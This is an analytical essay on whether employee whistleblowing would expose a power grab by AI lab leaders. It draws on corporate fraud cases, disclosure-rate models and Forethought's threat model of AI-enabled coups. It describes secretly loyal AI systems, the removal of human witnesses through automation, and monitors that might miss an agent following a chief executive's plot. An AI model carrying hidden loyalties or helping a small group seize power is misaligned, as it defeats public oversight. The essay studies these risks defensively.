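# Why corporate-fraud whistleblowing may not predict insider exposure of an AI lab power grab

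## What happened in the fraud cases, and what would a power grab be?

Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. An insider is someone whose job gives them access to facts that outsiders cannot see, such as the technician who runs a failing test or the engineer who writes the software behind it. Exposure happens when people outside the group responsible learn enough about its conduct to act. Most of the evidence on who speaks up, and why, comes from government agencies and from companies that cheated investors, customers or regulators.

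AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models. Some researchers fear that the leaders of a lab could use its AI for a power grab, an attempt by a small group to gain illegitimate control over a state or society. No such attempt is known. Some people are reassured by the thought that staff would notice and tell the public, as staff did at Theranos and Facebook. How reassuring those cases are depends on how closely a power grab would resemble them and on what insiders actually did in them.

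### Four company cases

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, offered to run blood tests on a drop from a fingertip. Prosecutors dated the conspiracy to defraud its investors from 2010 to 2015, and the company began testing patients in Walgreens pharmacies in the autumn of 2013, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeal ruling that upheld the convictions. Employees testified that the company's own device, the Edison, kept failing quality checks. They had reported this at the time to Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, who dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device.

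Two young employees took the matter further. Erika Cheung joined in 2013, straight from college, and saw quality tests on patients' samples fail repeatedly. According to the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for technology workers considering speaking out, senior managers told her that nothing was wrong, and she left after seven months. Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather George Shultz was a Theranos director, emailed Holmes on 11 April 2014 to complain of doctored research and ignored quality checks. KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016) reports that Balwani replied by belittling his grasp of basic mathematics. Shultz also wrote to New York regulators under an alias, and later helped John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter whose first article on the company appeared on 15 October 2015. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022), Carreyrou said the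 story would have been impossible without Shultz, Cheung and a third insider, Adam Rosendorff. Shultz called the technology's failure an "open secret" inside the company, so many more people knew about it than spoke out.

At Volkswagen, insiders objected to the fraud long before the public learned of it. When the company pleaded guilty, it admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice that its employees had set out to deceive American regulators and customers about diesel emissions from about May 2006. Supervisors had realised that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers under them wrote software, known as a defeat device, that recognised the fixed driving pattern of an official laboratory test. The car met the limits during the test, but the software cut back the emission controls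 on the road.

On 17 May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that the function served only to beat the test and must not go into the American cars in that form. That autumn, junior engineers, with their supervisors' support, took their objections to the supervisor in charge of engine development, who told them in November to carry on and not to get caught. A second contentious meeting followed in October 2007. In July 2012, engineers explained the software to two more supervisors, who both told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. Engineers raised concerns again over a refinement that tracked the steering wheel's angle, and a supervisor approved it in April 2013. In these admitted facts, nobody took the objections to a regulator during those seven years.

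Road tests by outside researchers led to the scheme's exposure. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research body, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). The project aimed to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). Nobody was looking for fraud, and the regulators' own routine tests had found nothing wrong. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, the university reported in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The testers submitted their final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen supervisors then spent more than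 a year giving regulators false explanations. An insider spoke up only after outsiders had the measurements and regulators were questioning the company. In August 2015, one employee defied instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently under test. Company engineers admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made it public on 18 September.

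Insiders at Boeing did a good deal to explain the two 737 MAX crashes but very little to reveal the danger beforehand. The aircraft entered service in 2017 with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked colleagues whether the design left the aircraft vulnerable if that sensor failed. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted that from November 2016 two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decide what training pilots need. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because he feared that exhausted workers were making mistakes. His warning did not concern MCAS. The public first heard of the software in November 2018, after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October and killed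 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed another 157. Pierson testified to Congress in December 2019.

Frances Haugen joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on the documents on 13 September 2021, and Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October. The documents included findings by Facebook researchers, from 2019 onwards, that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and staff warnings that a 2018 change to the news feed rewarded angry posts. Haugen complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, that the company had misled investors about such problems, which is an allegation of fraud. But the public was most upset about how the products worked,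 and much of that was lawful. Facebook replied that Haugen had misrepresented the research.

| Company | Conduct began | An insider objected | Public learned | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | 2010 (investor fraud, as charged) | 2013–14 | October 2015 | Three insiders and a reporter |
| Volkswagen | May 2006 | May 2006 | September 2015 | Road tests by outsiders |
| Boeing | November 2016 (deceit of regulators) | December 2015 (a question about the design) | November 2018 | A fatal crash |
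| Facebook | No single date; news feed change in January 2018 | By 2019 | September 2021 | One employee's copied documents |

People often cite Theranos, Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing together, but Theranos is the only one where insiders exposed a fraud that outsiders had missed. Frances Haugen exposed a great deal at Facebook, but even by her own account only part of it was fraud. The decisive evidence came from tailpipe tests at Volkswagen and from a crash site at Boeing. Somebody inside each of the four companies did object, usually years before the public knew and usually to a manager who had reasons not to listen. But insiders rarely went outside the company, which is what staff would have to do to expose a power grab.

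### Thirty cases drawn at random

Four famous cases are weak evidence for any forecast. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied a larger set to help governments design an office to receive reports about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. They included only cases from 1970 onwards, and the resulting sample runs from 1978 to 2020 and spans 15 industries. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. Where information was missing for some cases, they gave a range, so "57–67%" means at least 57% and at most 67%.

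Corporate fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing in these cases, but it made up only 23% of them. Safety violations made up 20%. About 43% of the organisations were government bodies, and the most common industry was intelligence. The median organisation had roughly 38,000 employees. The whistleblowers' average age was 45. At least 90% of them were insiders, and about four in five of those insiders were mid-level staff or executives. Cheung and Shultz were unusual in being new to their jobs.

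In four out of five cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a one-off event. Where Beri and Baker could find an end date, it had lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven, because a few very long cases raised the average. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, and at least 90% understood its general scope and nature. Between 20% and 33% reported wrongdoing they had taken some part in themselves.

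Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Most spoke up while still in the job. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half and helped those of a smaller group.

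Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27% had some financial motive, although few of them had any legal route to a reward. Whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves as principled, which Beri and Baker tried to correct for by comparing several accounts of each case and leaving a field blank when in doubt. They also point to an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who stood to collect large sums and still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. The most common deterrents were social pressure, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on a report, each present in at least 40% of cases.

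All of this describes people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known for it. Beri and Baker acknowledge that cases in which a report went nowhere, or in which nobody reported at all, rarely become public, so no list of notable whistleblowers contains them. They collected what they could on colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish. They also suspect that the low rate of anonymity reflects the sample, because a named hero makes a better news story. They are more confident about motives, but the pharmaceutical study supports their view less than it seems to, because everyone in it had also come forward.

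For the question of a power grab, this gap matters more than the small sample size. The data can show what whistleblowers have in common, but not how likely someone who discovers wrongdoing is to blow the whistle. The sample would look the same whether 5% or 95% of witnesses stayed silent. It leaves out people like the Volkswagen engineers who objected in 2006 and then went back to work.

### What a power grab would be

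*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group might use AI to take over a country. They use "coups" and "seizing power" to mean one person or a few people taking control of a sovereign state, an act they call wholly illegitimate. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are among the most likely to try.

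Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that rulers have until now been restrained by their need for other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the government and a population that turns up for work, and any of these people can refuse. Building a private army today would also take many people a long time, which makes it almost impossible to keep secret. Sufficiently capable AI could do all this work instead, which would remove the restraint. They describe three ways this raises the risk of a power grab, which they call risk factors.

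One route to a power grab is singular loyalty, where a company or government replaces its staff with AI systems that obey only its leader. Managers could do this openly, arguing that an AI engineer that follows every lawful instruction is more productive than one that refuses some on ethical grounds.

Another is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it works for. They compare such a system to a human spy. If a lab's internal systems had this loyalty and the lab used them to build their successors, it could pass to each new generation and eventually to systems that governments and armies rely on.

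The last factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use an AI system far stronger than anyone else's. Labs already use new models internally for months before the public sees them. If AI then speeds up AI research, a lead of months could become an enormous gap in ability. Executives could also restrict the strongest systems to themselves, citing security. The three factors reinforce one another, since an executive with exclusive access and an obedient AI workforce could much more easily create secret loyalties. In April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stressed that all three factors required AI far more advanced than what existed then.

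Their Forethought report includes a short scenario in which a company's chief executive seizes power. The company's AI systems take over AI development, then other mental work, then physical work, until they have replaced all the employees. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break the company up. The chief executive then orders the robots to build a swarm of tiny drones, uses the drones against key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

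Nearly everything that happens before the final order is something successful companies do or would like to do, which is to automate, raise capital and build. By the time there is an unmistakable crime to report, the company has no human employees left to report it. The scenario is fictional and illustrates one of several possible paths. Power could also shift more slowly, while the company still has plenty of staff.

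In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson compared a company's position with a head of state's. A president who removes the checks on presidential power does so openly and claims a legitimate reason at each step. A company has the advantage of having its own AI by default. But it has no claim to rule, so it would have to hide any loyalty to itself that it built into systems for others, and discovery even years later could ruin the plan. Davidson also doubted that a company could easily keep control of something as complicated as a modern military, whose contractors and security staff would be checking the designs. He thought it might be impossible.

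That comparison gives some support to relying on insiders. A lab would need secrecy more than a president would to seize power, and a single disclosure can do the most damage when secrecy is essential. But a power grab is harder to identify than fraud. Fraud involves a false statement, and an employee who knows the truth can recognize it, as when a company tells a customer that a product passed a test it failed. Whether something is a power grab depends on whether a claim to control is legitimate, and no quality check measures that. Some of the conduct would look much like ordinary lobbying, and some may not even be illegal, according to Forethought.

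### The inference and its five steps

The reassuring argument is that insiders exposed serious wrongdoing at Theranos, Facebook and other companies, so they would also expose a power grab at an AI lab, since that would be serious corporate wrongdoing too. The past cases serve as a reference class, the set of cases used to estimate how likely something is in a new case. The estimate is only as good as the resemblance between the past cases and a power grab.

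The two situations are alike in some ways. Theranos, like the AI labs, was a young, secretive Silicon Valley company with a famous founder, technically trained staff and a large promise to the world. Forethought also accepts a version of the argument for the present day, when any big secret project needs many people. It doubts that the argument will hold once that work is automated, so it recommends whistleblower protections as a failsafe behind other safeguards.

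"Insiders would expose it" also packs several events into one phrase, and all of them have to happen. If each step has some probability, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of exposure in time is the product of the five:

P(exposed in time) = P(notice) × P(judge wrong) × P(speak) × P(believed) × P(act in time)

If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. At 70% each, it falls to 17%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how a chain of likely events can be unlikely as a whole. Having more witnesses, however, raises the odds. One insider can complete the noticing, judging and speaking steps, so every additional witness gives those steps another chance. The other two steps depend on journalists, officials and the public, and extra witnesses help there mostly by corroborating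 one another, as they did for Carreyrou.

1. Someone notices. At Theranos the failed tests passed through the hands of very junior staff. Whether anyone at a lab would see comparable evidence depends on how many people still do the sensitive work once AI can do it, and on how quickly the plan moves.

2. That person judges it to be wrong. Even Cheung wondered whether her worries were unfounded until a reporter called, and she had patients to worry about. A power grab in preparation may have no victims yet, and the lab's leaders may sincerely describe it as the mission that everyone signed up for.

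3. The person decides to speak. The Volkswagen engineers stopped here for nine years. The law may offer no protection if the lab has broken none, and an employee may own shares worth a fortune. Much also turns on whether lab staff are readier to speak than engineers at a carmaker, and on what they fear from an employer who might soon control the police.

4. Others believe the insider. Many Theranos employees rallied behind Holmes after the first article, according to the Tech Worker Handbook. Evidence of a plan is harder to check than evidence of a failed blood test, particularly if no regulator has the legal power to demand the documents, or if the leaders have a respectable explanation ready.

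5. Others act in time. Sixteen months passed between the road testers' final report and Volkswagen's admission, and the delay cost the regulators nothing they could not recover later. With a power grab they might have no later. Speed matters again at this point, as does the strength of the accused, and so does the question of what exposure could achieve against people who no longer need anyone's cooperation.

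Officials who leak state secrets and conspirators who betray a coup also provide a reference class. Those they accused held state power or had a fair chance of getting it, and these cases offer evidence about all five steps at once.

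## Could a power grab be finished before anyone speaks?

The frauds at Theranos and Volkswagen ran for years, so an insider who hesitated, or whose manager ignored the first complaint, could still speak up months or years later. The decisive phase of a power grab at an AI lab might take only weeks or months, and staff who waited that long to speak up could be too late.

### Where the time goes in a fraud

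Exposure is delayed by the time it takes to discover the wrongdoing, report it and be heard. At Volkswagen, an engineer objected in the month the scheme began, but the public heard nothing for another nine years. Tyler Shultz complained to Elizabeth Holmes 18 months before the first newspaper article about Theranos. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, most whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, while ongoing wrongdoing lasted a median of three years. These figures don't separate the time before anyone noticed from the time when nobody listened.

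Larger surveys give only the total delay before detection. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asks its members every two years about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before it was detected. A third came to light within six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds and employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips uncovered about a quarter of all the frauds. Organisations with a formal reporting channel caught frauds after a median of 11 months, and those without one after 17.

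These numbers are probably too encouraging for a power grab. Nine in ten of the frauds involved theft or misuse of the employer's own assets, so the people at the top usually had good reason to want to hear about it, whereas lab leaders who were themselves plotting would not. The closest match is the 23-month median for owners and executives, and a six-month plot would be over in about a quarter of that time.

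Employees also play a smaller part when the company itself is the wrongdoer. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 became public, reading about 800 news articles per case. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own board or management exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers (investors who bet that a share price will fall) accounted for 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, and the SEC for 7%. Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the exposure, so for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press had named an employee, Sherron Watkins, as the whistleblower.

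Every fraud in that sample eventually came out. To estimate how many frauds never do, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the downfall of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron, Andersen's other clients got new auditors and came under closer scrutiny from journalists and investors. Dyck and colleagues assumed that these clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies beforehand, which they checked against eight measures of accounting fraud, and that the extra scrutiny uncovered all the fraud there was. On those assumptions, the share of fraud that normal scrutiny catches is the rate of fraud revealed at other companies divided by the rate revealed at Andersen's former clients.

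Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, the true share is lower. The estimate varies with the definition of fraud, and is 47% for securities fraud in general.

Together, the two studies imply that employees trigger the exposure of roughly one in 25 large corporate frauds, since about a third of frauds are detected and employees account for 12% of the 216 detected cases. The estimate is rough because the samples and definitions differ, and it leaves out employees who quietly persuaded a company to stop. It is still far lower than the Theranos case suggests, even though it counts exposures no matter how many years the employee took.

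### Counting person-years

A simple formula shows how the number of witnesses and the length of a plot combine. Suppose that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance per year of revealing it, and that each person decides independently. That chance is the disclosure rate, h. One person stays silent for t years with probability exp(−ht), where exp is the exponential function. If N people know, all of them stay silent with probability exp(−hNt). The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore

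P = 1 − exp(−hNt)

N and t matter only through their product, the total person-years that people have known the secret. Doubling the number of witnesses has the same effect as doubling the time.

If 1,000 people know about a fraud for ten years, that is 10,000 person-years, 400 times as many as the 25 for a plot that 50 people know about for six months. If h is 0.05, meaning each person has about a one-in-twenty chance of talking in any year, the probability that somebody reveals the plot is 71%. With ten people and three months, it falls to 12%. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured h for a plot of this kind.

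The 0.05 rate may be too high. At that rate, a secret known to 1,000 people would have an even chance of coming out within about five days. Companies keep large secrets for much longer. Shultz described the failure of Theranos's technology as an open secret among the staff, yet they kept it from the public for years. Either far fewer people understand a typical fraud than it appears, or the typical witness's chance of talking is much lower than one in twenty per year.

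The formula also gives only the chance that someone talks, and a disclosure takes time to have an effect. If journalists or officials need three months to check a story and act on it, only disclosures in the first three months of a six-month plot are useful. At h = 0.05 and with 50 people who know about the plot, the chance of a useful disclosure is then 46% instead of 71%. If journalists or officials need six months, the chance is zero, however willing staff are to speak. Shultz's 18 months would be three times the length of the plot.

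### What real secrets imply about the disclosure rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, made the best-known attempt to estimate the disclosure rate from history. Grimes wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true without anybody having talked. The model is nearly the same as the formula above, and its estimates of h come from three secrets that insiders revealed:

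- PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 after about six years.
- The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis. Grimes counted 25 years, from 1947 until Peter Buxtun's disclosure in 1972.
- Unsound forensic testing at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed in 1998, six years after first warning superiors about it.

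Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated h from that. The estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI. Even the FBI estimate is around 200 times lower than 0.05.

Grimes deliberately made the estimates low, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, mainly by counting far too many people as in on the secret. Overstating that number, N, makes the estimate, h, too small. The PRISM count is 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA, and the Tuskegee count is 6,700, a modern figure for the officers of the whole Public Health Service. The FBI count is 500 forensic staff, although only 28 analysts did the microscopic hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Counting only those 28 raises the FBI estimate to about 0.0044.

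The table applies these rates to the fraud and the two plots.

| Basis for h | h (per person per year) | Fraud: 1,000 people, 10 years | Plot: 50 people, 6 months | Plot: 10 people, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 0.05 | Almost 100% | 71% | 12% |
| FBI, 28 analysts | 0.0044 | Almost 100% | 10% | 1% |
| FBI, 500 staff | 0.000245 | 91% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| PRISM, 30,000 staff | 0.000004 | 4% | 0.01% | 0.001% |

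In three of the four rows, somebody very probably reveals the fraud. Only in the first row does anyone probably reveal even the larger plot. The fact that big corporate secrets nearly always come out therefore doesn't show that a small, quick one would. The PRISM case would give a rate of 0.05 only if just two or three people had known about the programme.

Grimes's paper needed a correction. Three days after publication, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that the equations went wrong whenever the number of conspirators changed over time. The original version applied the number at the end of the period to the whole of it. As conspirators died off, the calculated chance that the secret had ever come out went down, which is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced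 the product of people and time with a running total of person-years. The results for a constant number of conspirators did not change. For a power grab, the corrected version means that leaders who cut the number of witnesses late in a plot don't undo the risk they have already run. (Staff whom they dismiss also still know what they saw.)

The corrected figures give conspirators better odds than Grimes suggests when he concludes from them that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. At the lowest rate, a one-off secret shared by 1,328 people has just over a 5% chance of being exposed within ten years.

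### What the critics of the model add

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) raised several objections to the model. The objections are mostly sound, although Hagen wanted to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand, and some of the theories in the article deserve dismissal on other grounds.

All three of Grimes's cases are secrets that came out. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so the sample makes people look more likely to talk than they are. Dyck and colleagues' finding that two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected suggests the bias is serious. Grimes's inflated head counts have the opposite effect, making people look less likely to talk, and we can't tell from three cases which error is bigger.

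The cases also differ greatly from one another. Researchers published papers about the Tuskegee study in medical journals while it was going on, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Snowden took extraordinary personal risks and planned his disclosure with great care, so his case is a poor guide to what an average employee would do. The philosopher Dentith noted that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been part of the conspiracy. Whitehurst, for example, uncovered misconduct by others in the same laboratory. Hagen replies, reasonably, that all three worked inside the institutions concerned. But for a power grab, this shifts attention from the plotters to the people who work near them and might come across something. The number of such people depends on how the lab divides up its work and has little to do with how many people it employs.

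Another objection is that a leak doesn't always end a conspiracy, though Grimes assumed it does. The FBI ignored the hundreds of letters Whitehurst wrote to superiors between 1992 and 1997. Six years passed between the first warning and public exposure, which is longer than many frauds last. A better model would have separate rates for people speaking and people being believed, which Grimes's data mix together.

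The most important objection here is Hagen's distinction, borrowed from the philosopher David Coady, between a conspiracy that is exposed and one that fails. Many plots need secrecy only until they have achieved their aim. Hagen's example is the propaganda campaign for the Iraq war. Some mainstream writers now accept that it was a conspiracy, but too late to have much effect on the war. A company that commits fraud has to keep its secret indefinitely, because investors can sue and prosecutors can charge its executives years afterwards. The leaders of a successful power grab would no longer need secrecy once they had won, because they would control the prosecutors.

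### Silence and disclosure both spread

The formula assumes that each witness leaks or stays silent at random, independently of the others. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later use of the same model, Grimes describes the process as memoryless, meaning that the chance of a leak next month does not depend on what has happened so far. But employees watch what their colleagues do. If nobody else seems troubled, an employee may conclude that the project is harmless, or that objecting to it is dangerous.

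Suppose that in half of all groups, loyalty or fear keeps everybody quiet, so h is zero. In the other half, people discuss their doubts with one another, and h is 0.1. The average rate is still 0.05, but the chance that somebody reveals the 50-person, six-month plot drops from 71% to 46%, because half of the groups would never reveal it. Even with 1,000 people and ten years, the chance would not rise above 50%.

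Some evidence suggests that groups do behave this way. A later review found that at least 26 of the FBI's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony, which looks much more like a shared practice than 28 separate decisions. ACFE also found that the median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or three or more. If each extra person added an independent risk of exposure, frauds by larger groups should have been discovered sooner. This may be because accomplices can defeat controls that rely on one employee checking another's work, or because shared guilt gives each of them a reason to keep quiet. However, ACFE counted only perpetrators, so its figures provide little evidence about innocent bystanders.

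Disclosure can spread too, since an employee who sees a colleague go to the press may find it easier to follow. This helps mainly after the first person has spoken, by making the story easier to believe. But a plot lasting a few weeks might be over before a second witness decides whether to speak.

The plotters would also choose whom to tell. Ten people a chief executive has picked for loyalty are probably less likely to talk than ten random employees, so the 12% figure for the smallest plot is more likely to be too high than too low. But a plan to seize control of a country might horrify people who would tolerate falsified accounts, and they could disclose it at a far higher rate than fraud cases suggest.

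### Years of preparation, weeks of action

A good reply to much of this is that even if the decisive phase took weeks, the preparation might take years, and people could talk at any point during it. If the 50 people in the larger plot also knew about it through two years of preparation, the total would rise from 25 person-years to 125. At the FBI analysts' rate of 0.0044 per person-year, the chance that someone talks would rise from 10% to 42%. At a rate of 0.05, it would be above 99%.

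The strength of the reply depends on what there is to discover during those years. It is strongest for secret loyalties, because somebody has to build the hidden loyalty into an AI system, and it then has to stay hidden while other people use the system, test it and build on it. Volkswagen's defeat device was similar, in that an engineer could have found it at any time over nine years.

The reply is much weaker when the preparation looks like ordinary business. In Forethought's scenario, thousands of people would know about the automation and the factories, but they would not learn of a power grab from this, so their person-years would not count towards N × t. If the chief executive decides to seize power only at the end, or tells nobody, no one else can know of the plot until the order goes out. N may also shrink during the preparation, as AI systems take over the work of people who might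 have noticed something.

The length of the dangerous period would depend partly on how fast AI improves, which forecasters disagree widely about. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI to automate AI research within a few years and then improve very quickly. If that is right, a lab could suddenly stop needing its human researchers. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much slower change, with people still needed for much of the work long after that.

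These forecasts are about technology, and neither covers how long a power grab would take, but they matter for the odds of exposure. If 50 people have to keep a secret and h is 0.0044, the chance that at least one of them talks is 20% over one year and 89% over ten. The forecasters disagree too much for anyone to safely rely on the ten-year figure.

Even if AI progress is slow, a plot could be quick, because the leaders of a lab could choose when to begin. If Erdil is right, they could run an ordinary company for many years and start plotting only once their AI could do most of the work. The plot might then be as short as it would be under the faster forecast. A hidden loyalty is again the exception, because they would have to build it into their AI systems before other people came to depend on those systems.

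## Would any human witnesses be left?

The odds of exposure depend on how many people know about a plot and how long it lasts. The fraud cases had plenty of potential witnesses because the companies needed people to do the work. At a lab, AI could do that work, which would remove most of the human witnesses, although the AI systems might be able to report the plot.

### Why fraud took many hands

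A company can't run a large fraud without a lot of ordinary labour, and Theranos, Volkswagen and WorldCom all needed help from employees who could see the fraud. Technicians at Theranos had to run the blood tests, and engineers at Volkswagen had to write the software that cheated emissions tests. At WorldCom, an American telephone company that collapsed in 2002, accountants entered false figures in the books on their superiors' orders, and internal auditors later discovered the entries.

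The executives could not have done this work themselves, so they had to let other people see at least part of it, including junior staff like Erika Cheung who had not been chosen for loyalty. Most of these people kept quiet, but any of them could have talked.

### How the staff could drop out

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar first consider a lab like those of 2025, where many employees use the strongest models. Researchers need the models for their work, and some staff can use helpful-only models, which have few safety restrictions. If an executive used a model for something alarming, many colleagues would understand what the model could do.

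Competition pushes labs to automate their research, and once AI systems can develop new models, a lab can manage without most of its human researchers. It may then have no humans left to review a change to the training code or to question why one project is using so much computing power.

Access to the strongest models also narrows. Security restrictions may shut out most employees but not the chief executive, who could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal risk. Forethought expects employees would struggle to prevent this even if they wanted to.

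At the end of this process, the leaders can get work done without asking anyone who might refuse or report it. They may also be the only people who know how capable the newest models are.

The argument holds only if automation is nearly complete. If AI does 95% of the research, people may still do the part that matters most here, such as approving a training run. A lab that shrinks from 1,000 researchers to 50 loses most of its witnesses, but each of the 50 may see more than any of the 1,000 did. The leaders would have chosen which 50 to keep, however. AI systems can also leave detailed records of their instructions and actions, which a conversation between two executives does not. An employee with access to those records could learn more than Tyler Shultz did at Theranos.

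Labs could also decide to keep human witnesses. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could run all of them. They also want labs to share their strongest AI research models with employees and outside auditors, and to log and review how people use AI internally. They concede that some of these measures would slow work, and leaders could cite that as a respectable reason to refuse them.

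### How many people still do the work

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report on the figures, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

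Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind was. Using Claude to assess how much of its own developer's work it does is not ideal, so the 26% is only a rough figure, though the rise since February is harder to dismiss.

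Human supervision of AI agents can also be fairly limited. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. Both systems exist mainly to catch AI agents doing something dangerous, so they might miss an agent that faithfully carried out a chief executive's instructions.

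The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This means people still read what the AI writes and could expose wrongdoing they find there, but the bottleneck also gives the company a strong reason to automate the review.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out an outside assessment of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speed-up. But a summary by Globaia adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. So at Anthropic, at least,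 the researchers whose absence worries Forethought were still at work in late 2026.

Human witnesses may not be there for long. The Decoder describes a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, and Anthropic thinks it is already heading towards this. If the number of potential witnesses fell in proportion to staff, the exposure formula implies this would help plotters as much as making their plot 100 times shorter.

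Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, because nobody is yet sure that the resulting systems would have the right goals. Although Kaplan's concern is the systems' goals, the overseers would also be well placed to notice if their own bosses misused the systems.

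### What labs must disclose about internal models

Outsiders could make up for some of the lost witnesses if they knew how labs used their unreleased models. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025, labs had no duty to tell the public how capable those models were. Lawmakers have since introduced some duties to report on them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reviews those duties.

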